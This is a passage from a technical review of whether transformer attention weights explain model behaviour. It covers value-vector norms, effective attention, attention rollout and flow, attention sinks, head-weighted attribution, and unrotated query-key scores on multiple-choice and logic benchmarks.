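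Pruthi's result on BERT applies directly to transformers, since BERT is one. The objection about direction applies to every transformer because softmax makes all attention weights positive or zero, so no weight can show that a token counted against the output. Liu and colleagues saw this problem in VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images, and in their simpler models it got worse as they added layers. The unrotated query-key score can be negative, but its sign reflects how well a token matches the query, not whether the token counted for or against the output.

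## The view that attention weights are useful evidence once corrected

The case for attention weights rests on the weighted sum that a head computes. If a head read only the token at position $n$, it would add the vector $f(x_n) = W_O W_V x_n$ to the residual stream. Its output at position $m$ is $\sum_{n \le m} a_{m,n}\, f(x_n)$, so a weight of 0.3 means that the head multiplied that token's vector by exactly 0.3. A gradient or a deletion test estimates what would happen with a different input, whereas the weight is a number the model used on the actual input. The model computes the weights anyway, so collecting them usually takes little extra compute, but some fast implementations don't return them and researchers then have to run the text through the model again.

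Attention weights also seem to matter more in transformers than they did in the 2019 classifiers. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared models that used learned weights with models that used uniform ones. With uniform weights, a BiLSTM classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on each of their five tasks. The accuracy of DistilBERT, a small transformer, fell from 77.9% to 59.9% on MultiNLI and from 87.1% to 77.0% on SNLI, two tasks where the model has to relate two sentences. On film reviews, it fell by only one or two points.

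People who defend attention weights as evidence mostly accept that a raw attention map leaves things out, and they have proposed a correction for each omission.

### The length of the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its vector is very short. They therefore measure each token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\|a_{m,n} f(x_n)\|$.

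In the earlier example, the head gave key A a weight of 0.24 and key B a weight of 0.76. Suppose that $f(x_A) = (3, 0)$ and $f(x_B) = (0, 0.5)$.

| | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key A | 0.24 | 3.0 | 0.72 |
| Key B | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

B has about three times A's weight, but A contributes nearly twice as much to the output.

Earlier studies of BERT had found that its heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of each passage, and that changing those weights barely affected the predictions. Using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The correction therefore matters most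 for the tokens that dominate a raw attention map. The results also support an earlier guess that BERT's heads attend to the separator when the other tokens hold no useful information. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare words, although their weights were about as large.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested the method on a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the longest contribution, and compared the result with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contribution lengths. GIZA++, a dedicated word-alignment program, had an error rate of 21.0%. Contribution lengths are a decent improvement over weights, but a reference alignment records which words correspond, and the model need not have relied on those words. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms,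 this tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

Length also ignores direction. If $f(x_B)$ were $(-0.9, 0)$ instead, A would contribute $(0.72, 0)$ and B about $(-0.68, 0)$. Both contributions are long, but they nearly cancel. When Kobayashi and colleagues combine several heads, they partly address this problem by adding a token's vectors before measuring the length. Opposite contributions from two different tokens still appear as two large ones. Like an attention weight, a length is never negative, so Liu and colleagues' objection about direction applies to both.

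### Different weights with the same output

Suppose a head reads three tokens with one-dimensional value vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so no one could tell from the output alone which set the head had used.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that this is the normal situation in long texts. They call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Say a head reads $N$ tokens and its value vectors have $d_v$ dimensions. A change $\delta$ to the weights leaves the output and the total weight alone if

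$$\sum_n \delta_n f(x_n) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_n \delta_n = 0$$

The vectors $f(x_n)$ span at most $d_v$ dimensions, so the first condition gives at most $d_v$ independent equations, and the second adds one more. That leaves at least $N - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change while still meeting both conditions. Softmax never produces an exact zero for a visible token, so a small enough step in any of these directions also keeps every weight positive. With $d_v = 128$ and a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the last token's weights have at least 3,871 such directions.

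Their correction, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. If $T$ is the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_n)$, effective attention is the original row of weights minus its projection onto the space of rows that $T$ maps to zero. In the three-token example, both sets of weights reduce to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers no longer add to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

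BERT's heads have 64-dimensional values, so effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. Their correlation fell as the texts got longer. In effective attention, the middle layers no longer had a peak on the separator token. This agrees with the result from vector lengths, although both groups used the same Wikipedia data. Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention depends on text length. In a short text it equals the raw weight even if the value vector is tiny.

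The proof weakens the case for attention weights less than it may seem to. A researcher with access to the model can compute the weights from the queries and keys, as the model does, instead of inferring them from the output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues ignored this step, and finds that identifiability depends strongly on the size of the key vector when the step is included. A query with few dimensions can produce only a limited range of logits for a given set of keys, so the head could never have produced many of the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to weights that came from a separate search.

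Still, later layers receive only the head's output. If two sets of weights give the same output, the difference between them can't have affected the answer.

### What a position contains by the time a head reads it

Drawing an attention weight as a line between two words assumes that the vector at each position still represents its word. Brunner and colleagues measured how far this is true in BERT. They took the gradient of each internal vector with respect to every input token and calculated each token's share of the total. The median share of the token at the same position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last of the 12 layers. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors depended more on some other token than on their own.

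Yet a learned linear map could pick out the original word from the others in the text for 93% of the vectors in the last layer. A vector can evidently carry a lot of context and still be recognisable as its own word. It is therefore reasonable to label a position with its word, as long as one doesn't assume that everything a head reads there is information about that word.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input words. Both begin by averaging each layer's weights over its heads to get a matrix $W$, and then mixing in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, which carries each vector forward unchanged:

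$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

**Attention rollout** multiplies these matrices together, starting from the first layer. An input word's score is found by multiplying the weights along each path that leads to it, then adding up the products. **Attention flow** treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow between the input word and the position being explained, so the narrowest pipe limits each path.

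For example, take three tokens, A, B and C, and two layers. In layer 1, B's attention weights are 0.9 on A and 0.1 on itself, and C's are 0.1 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.8 on itself. In layer 2, C's weights are 0.8 on B and 0.2 on itself. Averaging each layer's weights with the identity matrix changes C's layer-2 weights to 0.4 on B and 0.6 on itself, and the layer-1 weights on A to 0.45 for B and 0.05 for C. Rollout from C to A is then $0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.21$, and flow is $0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45$.

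| Input token | C's raw weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The raw weights suggest that C ignored A, but much of what C read at B had come from A.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the input words one at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the model's confidence changed. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, where little mixing has taken place, raw attention had the higher correlation, at 0.69 against 0.32 for both rollout and flow.

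The improvement was much smaller on a DistilBERT model that classifies film-review sentences, where the correlation with input gradients was poor for raw attention (0.09), rollout (0.13) and flow (0.14). Neely and colleagues also doubt that such correlations can test an explanation. They compared five other explanation methods with one another and with attention. On DistilBERT, where they used rollout as the attention measure, the other methods had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of only 0.11 among themselves, and rollout agreed with them slightly better, at 0.17. When the methods agree this little, agreement with one of them is weak evidence of faithfulness. The verb test is better evidence because it compares attention with the effect of changing the input, but it covers only one small model and one narrow task.

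Both methods also make rough assumptions. They give the residual stream and the attention layer equal shares regardless of what the model does, and they ignore the value vectors, so a separator token with a large attention weight counts in full even if its value vector is tiny. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models with a causal mask, both methods favour early tokens, because later tokens can always attend to them. They recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends the flow method to decoders, the kind of transformer that generates text.

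Layer-wise relevance propagation includes more of the network. It starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. The shares should add up to the same total at every layer. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports that existing versions for transformers break this rule because they overlook positional encodings, and so lose a significant part of the relevance. By this account, an explanation that credits only the words and not their positions is incomplete, even if it traces the whole calculation.

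### Attention sinks

In many language models, the largest weights go to an attention sink at the start of the text. Every position can attend to this sink, and it may absorb weight that a head does not need to place elsewhere. Anyone who reads raw weights as importance would conclude that the start of the text is the most important part.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested whether sinks gather information about the text. They ran 64 Wikipedia extracts on four topics through three models, and trained a classifier to guess the topic from the internal vector at a single position. In layer 5 of Qwen-2.5-3B, the most-attended position received an average weight of 0.991 from the head that attended to it most. The classifier was right 21.9% of the time at that position, slightly below the 25% expected by chance.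 The positions where it did best (about 40% accuracy in Mistral-7B) received average weights below 0.01.

A result near chance is unsurprising for a sink at the first position, because the causal mask allows that token to attend only to itself, so its vector can't contain anything about the text that follows. Ruscio and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in which they moved the start token, a special token that some models add to every text, to position 8. The sink moved with it, and the new position received average weights of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral. The token could now attend to the text before it, and the classifier was right 37% and 34% of the time, respectively. Both results are above chance, but 64 texts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

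A sink can still pass on information about its token. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen, which doesn't add a start token, 300 prompts that differed only in their first token. In two heads that attended almost entirely to the sink, that token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output. In a third, it explained only 17%. If a model always begins with the same start token, the sink supplies the same signal for every prompt, so a large weight on it can't explain why the model answered one prompt differently from another.

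Norm weighting shrinks a sink if its value vector is short, as with BERT's separator. Researchers would have to check this for each model.

### Using ablations to decide which heads count

Averaging over heads, as rollout does, assumes that every head is equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show why this is a bad assumption in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a player's field goals, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances that appeared in the answer, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the passage.

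Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of a piece of text $s$, such as a sentence, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's total weight on $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random parts of the input for a set of training examples and record how the probability of the model's original answer changes. They then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict these changes. Explaining a new answer takes no further deletions.

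AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for every example, with a fraction of the computation, even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate. Using it to remove unimportant context also improved answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. This is probably the best evidence that weights contain usable information about what influences a modern language model. But the evidence of influence comes from the ablations, and the weights are used to predict that influence with less computation. A head may get a large coefficient because it attends to the parts of the context that influence the output, whether or not the head itself carries that influence.

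*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it averages each head's attention weights between a stretch of text and an image region, then uses the resulting 1,152 averages to predict the effect of blocking attention to that region. The method learns only from examples that the model answered correctly, so its explanations of wrong answers need separate testing.

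### Raw weights in studies of reasoning

Researchers also still use raw weights to find out where to look in a long text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences matter most when a model reasons step by step. They used 20 solutions that DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and half were wrong.

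For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences. They call these **receiver heads** and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest. Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). Receiver heads attended most to sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to calculations.

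Because attention weights do not measure causes, Bogdan and colleagues compared them with the results of two interventions. In one, they had the model rewrite its solution many times from a given sentence onwards and observed what changed. In the other, called attention suppression, they blocked all attention to a sentence in every head and measured the effect on the model's predictions for later sentences. A sentence's receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect in the rewriting test and 0.19 under suppression.

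These correlations are weak, though the one with rewriting was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions. The two interventions also correlated weakly with each other (0.20 across pairs of sentences), so part of the weakness may come from the interventions rather than the weights. Blocking attention also puts the model in conditions that did not occur in training.

Removing receiver heads gives some further support. Removing the top 512 receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 mostly random heads from the same layers cut it to 37%. With 256 heads removed, accuracy was 49% and 53% respectively, which is too close to show a difference. Position also complicates comparisons between sentences, because later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention but are closer to the sentences that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues do not fully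 correct for either effect. Receiver heads look useful for choosing which sentences to test, but a high score alone is poor evidence that a sentence changed the answer.

Another risk is that researchers will find a pattern even in noise if they choose the heads that show it and then measure it on the same examples. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) avoid this by selecting and measuring heads on different halves of their trials. Their models saw one letter per turn and had to decide which of two target letters had appeared more often. In each half, Xue and colleagues ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to the letters, kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of that attention, and then measured the attention of those heads in the other half.

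They also estimated how strongly each letter affected the answer, by regressing the model's preference on the letters at each position. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far too much influence. When the models reasoned first, all positions counted almost equally, as they should. But in the four models whose attention they recorded, the final step attended mainly to the first and last letters, with or without reasoning. Anyone judging by those weights would have concluded that the middle letters hardly mattered.

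The likely explanation is that the reasoning models had already counted the letters in writing. In Xue and colleagues' examples, attention moved through the sequence during the reasoning, and the final step attended partly to the written counts. They chose these examples as illustrations and accept that weights don't establish causal influence. To test the explanation, they propose changing the written counts or disrupting attention to them, then checking whether the answer changes.

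## The view that unrotated query-key scores show what a head selects

Tulchinskii and colleagues compare a head's query and key before RoPE rotates them. They think attention weights are the wrong starting point when a head has to choose between several pieces of text by their meaning. The rotation changes each comparison according to the distance between tokens, even when distance has nothing to do with the right choice. The corrections to attention weights described so far keep this effect because they start from the weight itself.

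Multiple-choice questions show the problem. One example asks which singer appeared in the film *A League of Their Own*. The options are Brandy, Madonna, Garth Brooks, Whitney Houston, "I don't know" and "None of the above", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The line breaks after the six options are tokens 33, 38, 46, 53, 62 and 70, so the first option ends 37 tokens farther from "Answer:" than the last. In the fastest-rotating pair of coordinates, that amounts to almost six extra full rotations. Moving Madonna from B to D would change that option's attention logit even if the query and key vectors before rotation stayed the same, although Madonna would still be the right answer.

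### Getting an answer out of one head

The method uses one query and one key per option. Let $N$ be the last token of the prompt, which is the colon after "Answer", and let $t_i$ be the line break after option $i$. The score of option $i$ in a given head is

$$S_i = q_N^\top k_{t_i}$$

with both vectors taken before RoPE. The option with the highest score is the head's choice.

The line break comes after the option's text, so it can carry information about all of that text. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tried other tokens and found that the full stop at the end of an option worked about as well. The option's letter was almost useless unless the prompt contained solved examples, and averaging over all of an option's tokens gave poor results.

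Most heads are useless for this purpose, so the method needs a way to pick one. Tulchinskii and colleagues calculate the scores for every head on 500 calibration questions with known answers, keep the most accurate head, and test it on another 9,500 questions. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the best one would look fairly good on 500 questions by chance alone, but chance would not make it accurate on the 9,500 new ones.

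The two filler options, which are never correct, help distinguish accurate heads from heads that pick by position or at random. A head that always picks the last option scores 25% on balanced four-option questions and almost zero when the fillers are added at the end. A head that picks at random falls to about 17%. Heads that were accurate with four options mostly stayed about as accurate with six.

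### Results on multiple-choice questions

Tulchinskii and colleagues compare the chosen head with the model's own output, the option letter the model gives the highest probability after "Answer:". They use four question datasets: MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge; CosmosQA, which tests understanding of short everyday stories; HellaSwag, which involves choosing the best ending for a described scene; and HaluDialogue, which involves choosing the best reply in a conversation.

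For Llama-3.1-8B zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt, they report that accuracy rises from 59.1% to 62.5% on MMLU and from 39.2% to 64.0% on HellaSwag. The table below shows slightly different figures for the same model, taken from the paper's comparison with other methods. The second number in each cell is permutation accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the method gets it right both in the original order and after the option texts are shuffled.

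| Zero-shot, Llama-3.1-8B | Model's own output | PriDe | Unrotated score, one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 / 48.4 | 62.4 / 52.9 | 63.4 / 52.8 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 / 73.0 | 84.7 / 79.2 | 84.0 / 78.3 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 / 22.2 | 63.0 / 50.9 | 63.4 / 53.6 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 / 37.0 | 58.3 / 47.4 | 57.0 / 42.6 |

On HellaSwag, the unrotated score gets many more questions right than the model's output does, and it is also more consistent. Of the questions it got right, 85% were still right after the reshuffling, compared with 57% for the model's output.

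But PriDe gains almost as much without using anything from inside a head. It estimates how strongly a model prefers each option letter regardless of the question and removes that preference from the output probabilities. On HellaSwag it gains 24.2 points, compared with 24.6 for the unrotated score. Most of the improvement in this model therefore seems to come from removing a bias towards certain letters. A hidden answer in the middle layers isn't needed to explain the improvement, since the information was evidently still present in the output probabilities. Tulchinskii and colleagues describe their score as more an analysis tool than a way of improving benchmark results.

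PriDe did much worse on Llama-2-7B. Its zero-shot accuracy was 15.5% on MMLU and 3.0% on HaluDialogue, compared with 26.7% and 21.1% for the model itself and 33.6% and 37.1% for the unrotated score. An accuracy of 3% is unlikely to arise by chance, and Tulchinskii and colleagues attribute the poor results to the filler options, which PriDe handles badly. Without the fillers, PriDe improved when the prompt included solved examples, but it was still less accurate than the unrotated score in the zero-shot setting.

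The unrotated score's advantage over the model's own output is also uneven across larger models. The next table gives zero-shot accuracy for three base models, with the model's output first and the unrotated score second.

| | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.7 → 56.7 | 60.3 → 61.0 | 75.3 → 74.5 |
| CosmosQA | 65.5 → 69.5 | 54.9 → 70.6 | 82.0 → 87.6 |
| HellaSwag | 71.6 → 74.9 | 33.5 → 60.9 | 82.5 → 82.1 |
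| HaluDialogue | 39.4 → 58.4 | 46.6 → 52.3 | 44.3 → 67.8 |

Llama-3-70B gains 23.5 points on HaluDialogue but nothing on HellaSwag, where the 8B model gains the most. In the large models, the method is weakest on MMLU. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that MMLU depends on general knowledge, whereas their score mainly reflects how an option's meaning relates to the question.

### How much of the gain comes from the answer format

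To answer "B", a base model has to work out which option is right and follow the convention of answering with a letter. The unrotated score skips the second step. If models mainly fail at that step, its advantage should shrink whenever the model gets help with the format, and it mostly does.

Adding five solved questions to the prompt raises Llama-3.1-8B's own accuracy on HellaSwag from 38.8% to 63.6%, and the unrotated score is then only 1.3 points ahead. On MMLU and CosmosQA, the model's output is slightly more accurate than the score. The score has a clear lead only on HaluDialogue, with 67.0% compared with 61.3% for the output.

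Tulchinskii and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on each benchmark and tested it on questions it had not seen. On HaluDialogue, fine-tuning raised zero-shot accuracy from 21.1% to 92.3% for the model's output and from 37.1% to 90.5% for the head's query-key score. Adding one solved example to the prompt then reduced accuracy to 47.4% for the output, but only to 85.8% for the score. The fine-tuned model had probably become dependent on one exact prompt format, and the head's scores were much less sensitive to it.

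Tulchinskii and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked models to answer while imitating an emotion or playing a character. Under these instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's output averaged 33.2% accuracy on HellaSwag, while the unrotated score averaged 62.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that already does well on multiple-choice questions, got no such benefit from the score. The researchers suspect that its developers had trained it heavily on this format.

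Cloze prompting avoids option letters altogether. The researcher shows the model the question without a list of options and measures how probable the model finds the text of each candidate answer. In a comparison on four-option questions, cloze prompting beat the unrotated score on every benchmark in the zero-shot setting, though mostly by small margins:

| Zero-shot accuracy | Cloze prompting | Unrotated score |
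|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| CosmosQA | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| HaluDialogue | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| HellaSwag | 0.52 | 0.38 |

With solved examples, the unrotated score caught up with the model's probabilities on MMLU and overtook them on CosmosQA. It stayed well behind on HellaSwag, at 0.44 against 0.54 with five examples. That makes sense, because the right ending in HellaSwag is the one that reads most naturally after the scene, which is what a language model's probabilities measure.

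These comparisons are also uneven, because the unrotated-score method uses 500 labelled questions to choose its head, whereas the model's zero-shot output uses none. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a fairer baseline would use the same 500 questions to correct the output probabilities.

### Newer models and written reasoning

Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, in *Think, Align, Select*, applied the score to newer models, including Qwen3 and several distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The models had to answer at once in one condition and could reason in writing first in the other. In the second condition, the researchers took the query from the token just before the final answer.

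| MMLU-Pro accuracy | Immediate answer: output | Immediate answer: score | After reasoning: output | After reasoning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.6 | 49.3 | 35.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.2 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 37.2 |

The unrotated score was more accurate than the model's output for all eight models tested when the model had to answer at once. When the model could reason first, the score was more accurate for three and less accurate for five, mostly by a point or two. An output accuracy of 15% is not far above the 10% expected by chance with ten options, and models trained to reason before they answer may simply do badly when the prompt forbids it.

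Still, the 45.0% for Qwen3-14B is impressive, because a single head, read before the model had written anything, did slightly better than the model's output after up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning. If this held up on other tasks, the score would be a substitute for written reasoning on multiple-choice questions that takes very little compute. Obozov and colleagues found smaller gains on their own variant of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Qwen3-14B went from 30.1% to 33.6% when answering at once, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B dropped from 34.8% to 34.1%.

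### Select-and-copy heads

Tulchinskii and colleagues propose that the accurate heads all act as **select-and-copy heads**, which match the query at the end of the prompt against the options, select the right one by its meaning, and pass information about it forward. The unrotated score measures only the selection, because it leaves out the value vector. Showing that models depend on these heads requires ablations, which Tulchinskii and colleagues also ran.

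The best heads are in the middle of the network. In Llama-2-7B they are mostly in layers 12 to 21 of 32, and heads 20 and 24 in layer 14 did well on all four benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they are somewhat later, in layers 16 to 22 of 28. Many of the best heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B are also among the best in its instruction-tuned version. But even the best heads can select different answers to the same question. On the question about the film, head 24 in layer 14 of Llama-2-7B selected the correct answer, Madonna, while head 20 in the same layer selected Whitney Houston.

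Tulchinskii and colleagues built a synthetic task from single words to test selection without requiring factual knowledge. A typical question asks which option corresponds to "mediterranean", and one of the options is that same word. Llama-2-7B does badly on this task when it has to answer with a letter. The unrotated scores of its ten best heads picked the right option between 81.5% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the head. Heads 20 and 24 in layer 14 remained accurate as the list grew to 24 options, while the model's own output fell below chance. Seven of the ten best heads were the same in English, Italian, French and Russian versions of the task.

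In the abstract, Tulchinskii and colleagues present select-and-copy heads as choosing by meaning. As evidence, they say the heads solve a synthetic task with "zero surface overlap" and are unaffected by which symbols label the options. They contrast these heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The appendices support a weaker version of both claims.

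In the synthetic task in Appendix H, the right option repeats the word in the question, so a head could solve it by matching identical words without representing what they mean. The task therefore can't show that the match is semantic. Asking for synonyms or translations would have tested this much better. The contrast with induction heads may well be right, because the query comes from the colon at the end rather than from a repeated word, so an ordinary induction head wouldn't be enough.

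In Appendix H, Tulchinskii and colleagues also replaced the labels A to D with other letters or with punctuation marks. The accuracy of the four best heads in Llama-2-7B declined. Head 0 in layer 12 stayed accurate throughout. Head 11 in layer 5 was accurate with punctuation marks, but in prompts without the filler options its accuracy dropped abruptly when the labels were letters. The best heads in Llama-3-8B were much more stable. Some heads in some models are therefore label-invariant, but the Llama-2-7B heads that did best on real questions are not fully so.

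### Finding the heads without labelled questions

Choosing a head by its accuracy requires questions with known answers. Tulchinskii and colleagues also propose **HeadScore**, which ranks heads from unlabelled questions. It is the product of two averages over a set of questions $D$:

$$\text{HeadScore} = \left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\sum_i \tilde a_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_i \tilde a_i \neq \hat\imath\,\big]\right)$$

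Here $\tilde a_i$ is the attention weight, calculated without RoPE, from the last token to the line break after option $i$, and $\hat\imath$ is the option the head picks most often. The first factor is high when the head puts a lot of weight on the options, and the second is high when it doesn't keep picking the same one.

For example, a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the options but picks C 95% of the time scores $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$. A head that puts 0.6 of its weight there and picks each of four options equally often scores $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$, ten times as much. But the formula doesn't use the correct answers, so the second head scores 0.45 whether it is right every time or picks at random. HeadScore can therefore be used to find heads that distinguish between options, but not to check whether they do so correctly.

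HeadScore works better in practice than this might suggest. According to Appendix K, the head with the highest HeadScore on real questions was also consistently accurate in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, as were many other highly ranked heads. In Llama-2-7B, the four most reliable of the 1,024 heads all ranked in the top 20 on the real benchmarks. Probably few heads put much of their weight on the options and vary in which option they favor without helping to answer the question.

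The abstract makes the stronger claim that HeadScore recovers the best heads found with labels "on every tested model". Finding "many" of the top heads in a few models is a good result for a method that uses no labels, but it isn't the same as recovering the supervised ranking. HeadScore alone would give a useful shortlist, and choosing from it would still require some labelled questions.

### The same score applied to logic

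In February 2025, an overlapping group, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues, extended the method to true-or-false questions in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*. They give the model a set of premises and ask whether a statement follows from them. In a typical prompt, every jompus is opaque, each zumpus is not, and so on through several invented categories, and the question is whether Polly is opaque.

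For each possible answer $a$, they take the query at the answer token and the key $k_s$ at the line break after the statement:

$$S(a) = q_a^\top k_s, \qquad a \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

This method treats the answer with the higher score as the head's choice. It scores two queries, one for "true" and one for "false", against the same key, whereas the multiple-choice method scores one query against several keys, as a head does when it distributes its attention. Each query has its own softmax, so softmax never compares "true" with "false", and a higher score for "true" doesn't mean that the head selected "true" over "false".

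Tulchinskii and colleagues also introduced an influential argument for unrotated scores. They write that, unlike raw attention weights, these scores are "independent of positional encoding" and so measure only semantic alignment. The formula contains no rotation, but the logic task gives little reason to worry about distance anyway. "True" and "false" would stand at the same place in the prompt, with the same fixed text between them and the statement, so RoPE would apply the same rotation to both comparisons in every question. The rotation could still change which answer scores higher, but neither answer would gain from being closer to the statement.

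### Results on ProntoQA-OOD

The main benchmark is ProntoQA-OOD, a generator of logic puzzles about invented categories. One version needs only modus ponens, the rule that if A implies B and A is true, then B is true. A harder version combines six rules. Tulchinskii and colleagues balanced true and false answers, and positive and negative statements. They used 600 questions to choose the best head for each setting and tested it on the rest, about 2,750 to 6,400 questions per setting.

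DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shows the pattern most clearly. On one-step modus ponens, the model's output was right 98.7% of the time and the best head 98.2%. At five steps, the output was right 63.0% of the time and the best head for that depth 84.2%. On five-step problems with all six rules, the figures were 54.1% for the output and 70.7% for the best head. Irrelevant premises similarly lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's output. With five added to a one-step problem, its output was right 75.2% of the time and the best head 94.3%.

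The paper's claim that the best head is consistently better than the output is too strong. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the output did better by 2.5 points at four steps of modus ponens and by 3.6 points at five. For the instruction-tuned version, the output did better at two to five steps. Some of the numbers also look like copying errors. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with one to five irrelevant premises are identical, to four decimal places, to its results with one to five reasoning steps.

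As in the multiple-choice experiments, the head gets labelled calibration data but the model's output doesn't. A model that tends to answer "true" will score close to 50% on balanced questions even if its probabilities separate true statements from false ones fairly well. Tuning the threshold between the two answers on the same 600 questions would show how much of the gap comes from this bias. The paper doesn't include this baseline.

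### Transfer to other logic questions

If a head responds to logical validity, it should also work on logic questions written in a different style. Tulchinskii and colleagues took five heads per model that had done well on ProntoQA-OOD and tested the same heads on two other datasets. PARARULE Plus has short descriptions of people, along with rules such as "Strong people are smart". Extended-Multi-LogiEval has everyday scenarios with yes-or-no questions, most of them generated by GPT-4o from the templates of an older benchmark. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across reasoning depths for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

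| Layer and head | PARARULE Plus | Extended-Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 26 | 55.0–74.2% | 51.1–54.0% |
| 22, 24 | 61.5–65.6% | 55.0–65.7% |
| 25, 22 | 53.6–62.3% | 47.7–51.9% |
| 21, 12 | 44.5–52.0% | 57.3–76.8% |
| 22, 16 | 23.9–34.2% | 46.9–52.7% |
| Model's own output | 45.2–52.1% | 48.4–51.5% |

On PARARULE Plus, three of the five heads were more accurate than the model's own answers at every depth, in several cases by more than ten points. This is decent evidence that the heads respond to more than the wording of ProntoQA-OOD. The model's answers are a low baseline, though, since they were right only about half the time.

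On Extended-Multi-LogiEval, the gains are less consistent. Head 12 in layer 21 is the best of the five, although it was no better than the output on PARARULE Plus. Head 26 in layer 22, which the paper highlights as generalising across datasets, beats the output at every depth, but by less than a point at depths one and four. With 1,300 and 700 questions at those depths, the standard error is between one and two points, so these two differences could easily be due to chance. Only head 24 in layer 22 has a clear advantage on both datasets.

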